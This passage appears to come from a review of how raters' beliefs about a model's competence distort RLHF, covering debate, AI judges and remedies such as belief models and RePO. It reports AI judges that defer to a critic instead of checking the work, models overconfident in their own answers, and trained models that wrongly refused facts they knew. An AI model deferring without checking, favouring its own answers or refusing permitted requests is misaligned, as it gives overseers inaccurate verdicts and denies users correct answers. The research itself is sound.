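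In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge also stopped checking the solutions itself. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, had done so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it summarised the critic's opinion instead. This looks like over-reliance by a model, although five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

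In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 human judges across five experiments on obscure scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When judges talked with a single adviser instead, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

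The single adviser had little chance of helping, because the researchers assigned it the true claim in half of the cases and the false one in the rest. A judge who always believed it would have been right half the time. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the author defend its own solution. Even the debate result is modest. The percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing, although judges did improve on their earlier opinions.

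Carro and colleagues do not report telling the judges how accurate the debaters were. But a debate gives judges a strong hint, because two advisers who contradict each other can't both be right. In Jain's experiment, too, showing raters two opposing arguments removed the over-reliance that a single full argument had caused. It also removed the benefit of seeing an argument, so raters did no better than they had alone, possibly because they ignored both sides.

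AI judges gained less from debate. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (which could be chance), and the small Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could mislead them on more questions than it could help with. But in an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models playing the part of particular people were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

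### Do AI raters misjudge other models in the same way?

An AI rater's accuracy also depends on what it knows. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that models judge others' answers more accurately on questions they can answer correctly. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models were worse at judging answers that they could not have improved unaided. An AI rater that is weaker than the model it rates therefore faces the same problem as a person who knows less than the model.

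An AI rater that knows more than the learner can show something like the original curse of knowledge. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to estimate the chance that a student would get the next step of a problem right. Its estimates were 33 points too high on average, and 47 points too high when it had more context about the student. GPT-4.1 also barely distinguished the steps students got right from those they got wrong.

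Models are better at predicting each other, but apparently not because they know much about the model they are predicting. According to *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct better than Llama3-70B did. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared a model's confidence in its own success with the average confidence of 20 models. The average was the better predictor in all but one case, where the two were nearly equal. Both results suggest that models mainly estimate how hard a question is and take little account of which model is answering. Such estimates would tend to be wrong for a model with unusual strengths, as human projections are.

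Models can be more confident in an answer when it is labelled as their own, an error with no obvious human equivalent in rating work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented answers either as the model's own or as the user's. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B was up to 37 points more confident in answers labelled as its own, depending on the measure of confidence. The differences were much smaller for Qwen3 30B. A developer who asks a model to grade its own earlier replies could easily collect too many approvals.

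AI raters also tend to doubt the same correct answers. In Yue and Vance's experiment, which used four judges from different laboratories, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Taking a majority vote of five judges did not solve the problem. At the same strictness, the vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state capitals, and the two models trained with it later refused 85% and 95% of the ones they had known.

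## What reduces the distortion?

Developers can try to correct raters' beliefs about the model before the raters choose, or they can adjust for those beliefs in training.

Suppose raters think the robot by the stream lands 30% of its jumps, when it lands 90%. A developer can correct this belief by showing raters a fair sample of jumps, after which they should start to prefer the stone. To correct for the belief in training instead, the developer has to work out that raters avoid the stone because they expect a fall, and that they would be happy with a landing. The robot can then learn from practice how often it lands. The first approach requires good information about the model, which developers can usually get by running it, while the second requires good information about the raters, which developers rarely collect.

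Developers can also test which facts the model can state correctly and filter out demonstrations that contain other facts. This doesn't work for comparisons, because the rater's belief affects only which answer they pick and adds no facts that could be filtered out.

### Telling raters about the model

The simplest remedy is to tell raters what the model can't do. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about known limitations, such as a car that can't turn as sharply as most, and giving them forecasts of the model's strengths and weaknesses. They warn that raters may need technical knowledge to understand this information.

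A number should help more than a general warning. The rater who knew 70% of the real rulings, and believed that 95% of the model's were real, gave an unfamiliar one an 85% chance of being real. If the developer tells them that the true figure is 80%, the same calculation gives

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.55

and a careful rater would then look the ruling up. A note that the model "sometimes makes mistakes" gives them nothing to calculate with.

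It is less certain that raters would use the number. Helpdesk experts explained better when they had accurate ratings of the person asking, but raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study relied too much on an assistant even when shown fairly accurate confidence scores. Those raters saw the assistant's verdict along with the score. Giving raters the number before they see any answers might work better, though this is a guess.

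### Showing raters what the model does

Dandekar and colleagues also recommend collecting comparisons in rounds. In each round, raters watch samples of the current model's behaviour and then give comparisons, which the developer uses to train the model. The next round starts with samples from the new version. The only extra step is running the current model. Raters may also see how their choices are changing it.

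The researchers cite their driving study as evidence that this can work. In that study, one group saw a video of a flawless drive and another saw a video of crashes. The results show that a video can change people's preferences, but the researchers did not measure whether either group ended up with an accurate belief about the car.

A fair sample can also mislead if it is small. Suppose the robot lands 60% of its jumps, so the stone is the better choice, and raters judge only by the clips they see. If they watch five random jumps, there is a 32% chance that most of them are falls. With 25 jumps, the chance is still 15%. If five raters all watch the same five clips, they share any wrong impression those clips give. If each rater instead gets a separate random sample of five, the chance that the majority is wrong drops from 32% to 19%, so developers should avoid showing everyone the same introductory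 video.

Showing raters the current model causes another problem when the model could still improve. Raters who see a fair sample of a robot that needs more practice at jumping will keep it on the path. The robot then doesn't practise jumping, so the samples in the next round look no better and the raters repeat the mistake. The developer could break the cycle by letting the robot practise jumping regardless of what the raters prefer, or by telling raters how much similar robots have improved.

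Samples that teach raters what the model can do are harder to choose for a language model. A clip of a car overtaking shows immediately whether it succeeded, but a rater who reads ten answers about housing law and can't check them learns only that the model sounds confident. The developer would have to pay someone to check the rulings the answers cite, then mark for raters which ones are real.

### When does calibration become manipulation?

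A developer who can shift raters' preferences with a video can shift them in whichever direction suits the company. Dandekar and colleagues consider it truthful calibration to show raters unfiltered samples from the current model, because these represent how it actually behaves, but manipulation to show a selection that hides its failures. They object to misleading samples because these undermine the raters' autonomy and the reliability of the data.

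This criterion works less well for rare failures. If a car crashes on 2% of its drives, a random sample of 20 drives contains no crash 67% of the time, and most raters who see such a sample will conclude that the car never crashes. A developer could give them a more accurate belief by showing three crashes and saying that crashes happen on 2% of drives, although those clips are not a representative sample. A better criterion may be whether raters end up with an accurate belief, and whether they would object if they knew how the developer chose the clips.

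The rule about representative samples is also in tension with the same researchers' idea that the best belief is the one that trains the best policy. Raters who overestimate the robot's skill sometimes give clearer labels than raters who judge it accurately, so a developer could improve the data by exaggerating that skill. The rule forbids this, and it is the safer guide because exaggeration helps only if the developer already knows which choice is better. In that case, the developer has little reason to ask raters.

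### Changing the question instead of the belief

Developers can also leave raters' beliefs alone and change how those beliefs affect their choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* used the game in which a van crosses a grid and avoids sheep to test three ways of making people's choices fit either the partial return formula or the regret formula. Partial return ignores the future and regret assumes a perfect driver, so a rater who followed either formula exactly would keep their doubts about the van out of the data.

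In one experiment, the researchers showed the relevant totals beside each clip, which they could do only because they had set the points themselves. In another, they taught people to calculate the totals and choose based on them. In the last, they changed only the question. They asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" and the other groups either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

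The table gives the share of people's choices that matched the formula.

| Intervention | Formula | Control group | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the totals | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the totals | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training raters | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training raters | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training raters, then switching to a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
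| Training raters, then switching to a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

It was easier to make people ignore the future than to make them consider it more carefully, partly because most control groups already chose much as the regret formula predicts. Training in regret did not carry over to a new game. The researchers suspect fatigue, and people trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained in partial return. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, rewording the question to encourage choices based on regret lowered the match with the formula from 65.9% to 61.2%, a change that could be due to chance.

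The large differences from showing the totals are based on about 40 people per group. The other experiments had nine or ten per group, and their significance tests treated several hundred choices as independent, although choices by the same person tend to be similar. Their results are less certain than the p-values indicate. In the training experiment, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret, so the remaining participants may have differed in more than their training.

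The researchers then learned rewards from each group's choices and trained a simulated van on them. They counted the van as near-optimal if its performance was at least 90% of the way from random to perfect driving. Most of the interventions produced near-optimal vans more often. But training people in partial return produced them less often in the original game, even though those people's choices fitted the formula much better. The researchers attribute this to information about the rewards that partial-return comparisons don't reveal. Raters can follow a formula well and still produce poor training data if the formula leaves out something the learner needs.

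The researchers say their methods change how people express their preferences, not what they want. This is easy to accept in a game where they had taught everyone how points were scored. Even there, people trained in partial return rated their agreement with that rule at only 4.2 out of 7, while those trained in regret rated theirs at 6.3. Chatbot raters have goals of their own, and asking them about "immediate outcomes" could make them forget consequences that matter to them.

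A chatbot version might use the question "Which answer would be better if the conversation ended here?" This should stop raters from guessing how well the model will handle the tenant's next message. It would also remove their reason to reward a model for first asking which country the tenant lives in. It might also make raters less likely to override their own judgement to teach the model better norms. The paper cites experiments by Lauren Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes did this when they thought they were training an AI.

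### Working out a false belief from behaviour

Other researchers accept the feedback as it is and try to infer the belief behind it. Suppose someone steering a boat towards a dock always turns too late and hits the bank. Taken literally, their steering shows that they want to hit the bank. A better explanation is that they want to reach the dock but think the boat responds faster than it does. An algorithm can compare such explanations by calculating how likely the observed steering would be under each combination of goal and belief:

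P(behaviour | goal, belief)

If a person overshoots a dock once, a slow boat and a wish to crash may explain the trip equally well. But if they overshoot ten docks in ten different directions, a slow boat explains every trip, while to explain them by a wish to crash we would have to assume a new target each time.

Dandekar and colleagues describe two methods of this kind. Reddy and colleagues (2018) estimate what demonstrators misunderstand about their environment, and Gong and Zhang (2020) infer both a person's goals and their false beliefs about the environment from preferences. Marklund and Van Roy's formula, which estimates rewards separately from the rater's expectations, has a similar purpose. The first two methods concern beliefs about how the world works. To apply them to beliefs about competence, researchers would have to estimate, for example, how well a rater thinks an agent steers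 a boat instead of how fast the rater thinks the boat turns.

### Crediting feedback to what the rater thought happened

Lang and Forré propose a theory in which feedback counts towards what the evaluator thought happened, such as the robot hand's apparent grasp.

Their belief model has four parts: the features of behaviour that the person cares about, how much of each feature a behaviour really contains, how much the person believes it contains, and any known limits on how the person might value the features. The person's ratings and the true worth of the behaviour use the same values but different amounts:

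rating = Σ (believed amount of feature × value of feature)

true worth = Σ (actual amount of feature × value of feature)

A simplified version of one of their examples has three computer programs, with made-up ratings.

| Program | What it contains | What the evaluator believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It works and is simple | The same | 4 |
| B | It works but has a security hole | It works | 3 |
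| C | It works but has a security hole | The same | −2 |

Ordinary training would assign 3 points to a working program with a security hole, based on program B's rating. With the belief model, the developer knows that the evaluator thought program B had no hole, so the 3 points are for working. The developer can then infer from program A that simplicity is worth 1, and from program C that a security hole is worth −5. Program B's true worth is therefore 3 − 5 = −2.

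Without program C, the ratings would fit any value for a security hole, including a positive one. Lang and Forré call what the ratings leave open the ambiguity, and write it as

ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

V is the set of values the evaluator might hold, and E converts values into ratings. ker(E) ∩ V is the set of changes in value that V allows and that leave every rating the same. Λ converts those changes into differences in true worth. If those differences are all zero, the model is complete, and the developer can recover what the evaluator wants. The evaluator can miss some security holes, as long as they recognise enough others elsewhere for their ratings to reveal how much they dislike security holes.

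Developers will never know exactly how an evaluator thinks, but they can use a belief model that covers the true one. A model does this if, for any values that the true model allows, it can reproduce both the ratings and the true worth of every behaviour. The two models can use different features. For example, if the evaluator thinks only in terms of "unsafe" programs, the developer can list leaked passwords and crashed servers separately and give them the same value. The extra detail may leave more ambiguity, because the evaluator may have to spot examples of each problem. But if the covering model is complete, the developer can recover the evaluator's goals without knowing the true belief model.

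Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal activity of a large AI model. To reproduce an evaluator's blind spots, the developer could prompt the AI to imitate a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, weaker version of it. They call this preliminary and have not tested it. The theory assumes that evaluators give exact scores, and the guarantee is weaker for comparisons.

The evaluator's beliefs are about what a behaviour contains, but the same mathematics could also represent beliefs about competence. The evaluator would see an unfinished clip, and the features would describe how the whole task ends. A rater who sees the robot step onto the stone and gives it a 30% chance of landing has a belief of 0.3 for a landing and 0.7 for a fall. If a landing is worth 1 and a fall is worth −1, the rating is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, the same value as in the belief-based formula.

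The model of the evaluator would mainly have to change in how it represents beliefs. It currently treats an evaluator's belief as depending only on what they observe in the behaviour itself, but a belief about competence also depends on who the rater is and what else they have seen the AI model do. A rater who watched three falls this morning may rate the same clip lower than they did yesterday, so the developer would have to keep measuring the belief as the AI model and the rater's experience of it change.

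### Taking account of which model wrote the answer

Suppose two robots step onto a stone in a stream and fall in, one because it is clumsy and the other because the stone is wet. A training method that assumes both robots made the best possible decisions has to attribute both falls to the stream. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho et al., 2025) avoids this mistake by labelling each clip with the policy that produced it.

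Kim and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models in a method called RePO. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores each token by how much more likely the model in training is to write it than the model it started from. RePO adds a term for the rest of the answer:

score = α × [log(π(token) / π_ref(token)) + average of log(π(later token) / μ(later token))]

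Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, μ is the model that wrote the answer, and α sets the scale. The added term lowers a token's score if the text after it was likely under μ but is unlikely under π. When developers don't know μ's probabilities, they can use a simpler version of RePO that sets μ to 1, as if the answer had been certain.

The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It also includes KTO, an earlier method that learns from separate good and bad labels.

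| Test | DPO | KTO | RePO | RePO without the author's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, win rate adjusted for length) | 32.9% | 52.3% | 55.1% | 51.7% |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests, win rate) | 44.5% | 63.9% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 56.7% | 67.4% | 65.5% | 65.7% |

RePO beat DPO on all four tests but beat KTO on only one. DPO's scores also vary a lot within the paper. In another comparison with the same base model, DPO scored 63.7% on MATH, which reduces RePO's lead from about 9 points to 2. A version of RePO given no information about the author did nearly as well as the full version, so most of the gain over DPO probably comes from other parts of the method.

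These results also provide little evidence about raters' beliefs, because no people supplied the training preferences. Kim and colleagues used synthetic comparisons for the chat tests and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones for mathematics. More importantly, μ is the model that wrote the answer. A rater who mistakes a small model for a leading one has a different μ in mind, so RePO would correct for the wrong policy.

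### Doubting the agent or disliking the risk

Any attempt to correct for raters' beliefs in training faces an identification problem, because different combinations of goals and beliefs can lead to the same choice. In Dandekar and colleagues' simplest example, an agent chooses between a safe step that earns nothing and a risky step after which it may win or lose. A rater who prefers the safe step may doubt the agent's ability or may strongly dislike losing.

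Suppose two raters compare stepping onto the stone with staying on the path. Both value a landing at 1 point.

- Ana gives the robot a 30% chance of landing and values a fall at −1. For her, the stone is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.
- Ben gives it a 90% chance and values a fall at −13, perhaps because the robot is expensive. For him, the stone is worth 0.9 − 1.3 = −0.4.

With k still at 5, Ana and Ben each choose the stone 12% of the time. A million more labels on this pair would make that estimate very precise, but a developer still couldn't tell which rater is Ana. If the robot really lands 90% of its jumps, Ana would want it to jump once she knew that, but Ben still would not. A developer who mistakes Ben for Ana will train a robot that takes risks Ben had good reason to reject.

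Different questions can separate them.

| Extra question | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| How often do you think this robot lands? | 30% | 90% |
| Same two clips, but with a robot that the rater knows lands 90% of its jumps | Chooses the stone 98% of the time | Chooses the stone 12% of the time |
| Finished clips: a fall, or staying on the path | Chooses the path 99% of the time | Almost always chooses the path |
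| Finished clips: a fall, or staying dry but losing 5 points | Almost always chooses the fall | Almost always chooses staying dry |

Raters who see finished clips don't have to guess what the robot will do, but the clips help only if their outcomes are well matched. Almost everyone prefers that the robot stay dry, so comparing a fall with staying on the path hardly distinguishes Ana from Ben. Comparing the fall with another loss measures how bad each of them thinks the fall is.

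Asking people directly for their belief is easy, but their choices may not match the number they give. Telling them the robot's success rate avoids that problem but works only if they believe it. A developer could use both methods on a small share of the comparisons and check whether the results agree. For the tenant's question, the developer could tell some raters how often the model's rulings are real before they compare the answers. If they then switch to the answer that names rulings, they had probably doubted the model. If they still prefer the cautious answer, they may think even a small chance of an invented ruling is too much for someone who could lose a court case.

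*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* suggests combining comparisons that answer different questions. For example, asking about outcomes shows that people prefer winning a lottery to losing it, and asking about decisions shows that they think buying a ticket is a mistake, but neither answer can be inferred from the other.

### Tests with real raters and a full training run

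A convincing test of a remedy would use real raters, measure or change their beliefs about the model's competence, and train a model on their feedback, but none of these studies did all three.

| Remedy | Real raters | Competence beliefs | Training on the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing driving videos (Dandekar and colleagues) | Yes | Changed by the videos | No |
| Showing totals, training raters or rewording questions (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*) | Yes | Not studied | Yes, in small grid games |
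| Separating rewards from expectations (Marklund and Van Roy) | Simulated | Not studied: the false belief was about walls | Rewards only, in a small grid |
| Belief models (Lang and Forré) | No | Not studied | No |
| RePO (Kim and colleagues) | No | Not studied | Yes, with language models |

Dandekar and colleagues leave a full training run on human labels to future work, because it would need many more comparisons than their study collected. A first version could use coding agents, because a computer can test their finished work. Researchers would show half the raters a fresh sample of the agent's past attempts, with the test results, and show the other half nothing. All the raters would estimate the agent's success rate and then compare the same unfinished attempts. Because two training runs can differ by chance, the researchers would train several agents on each group's choices and count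 how many tasks each agent completes.
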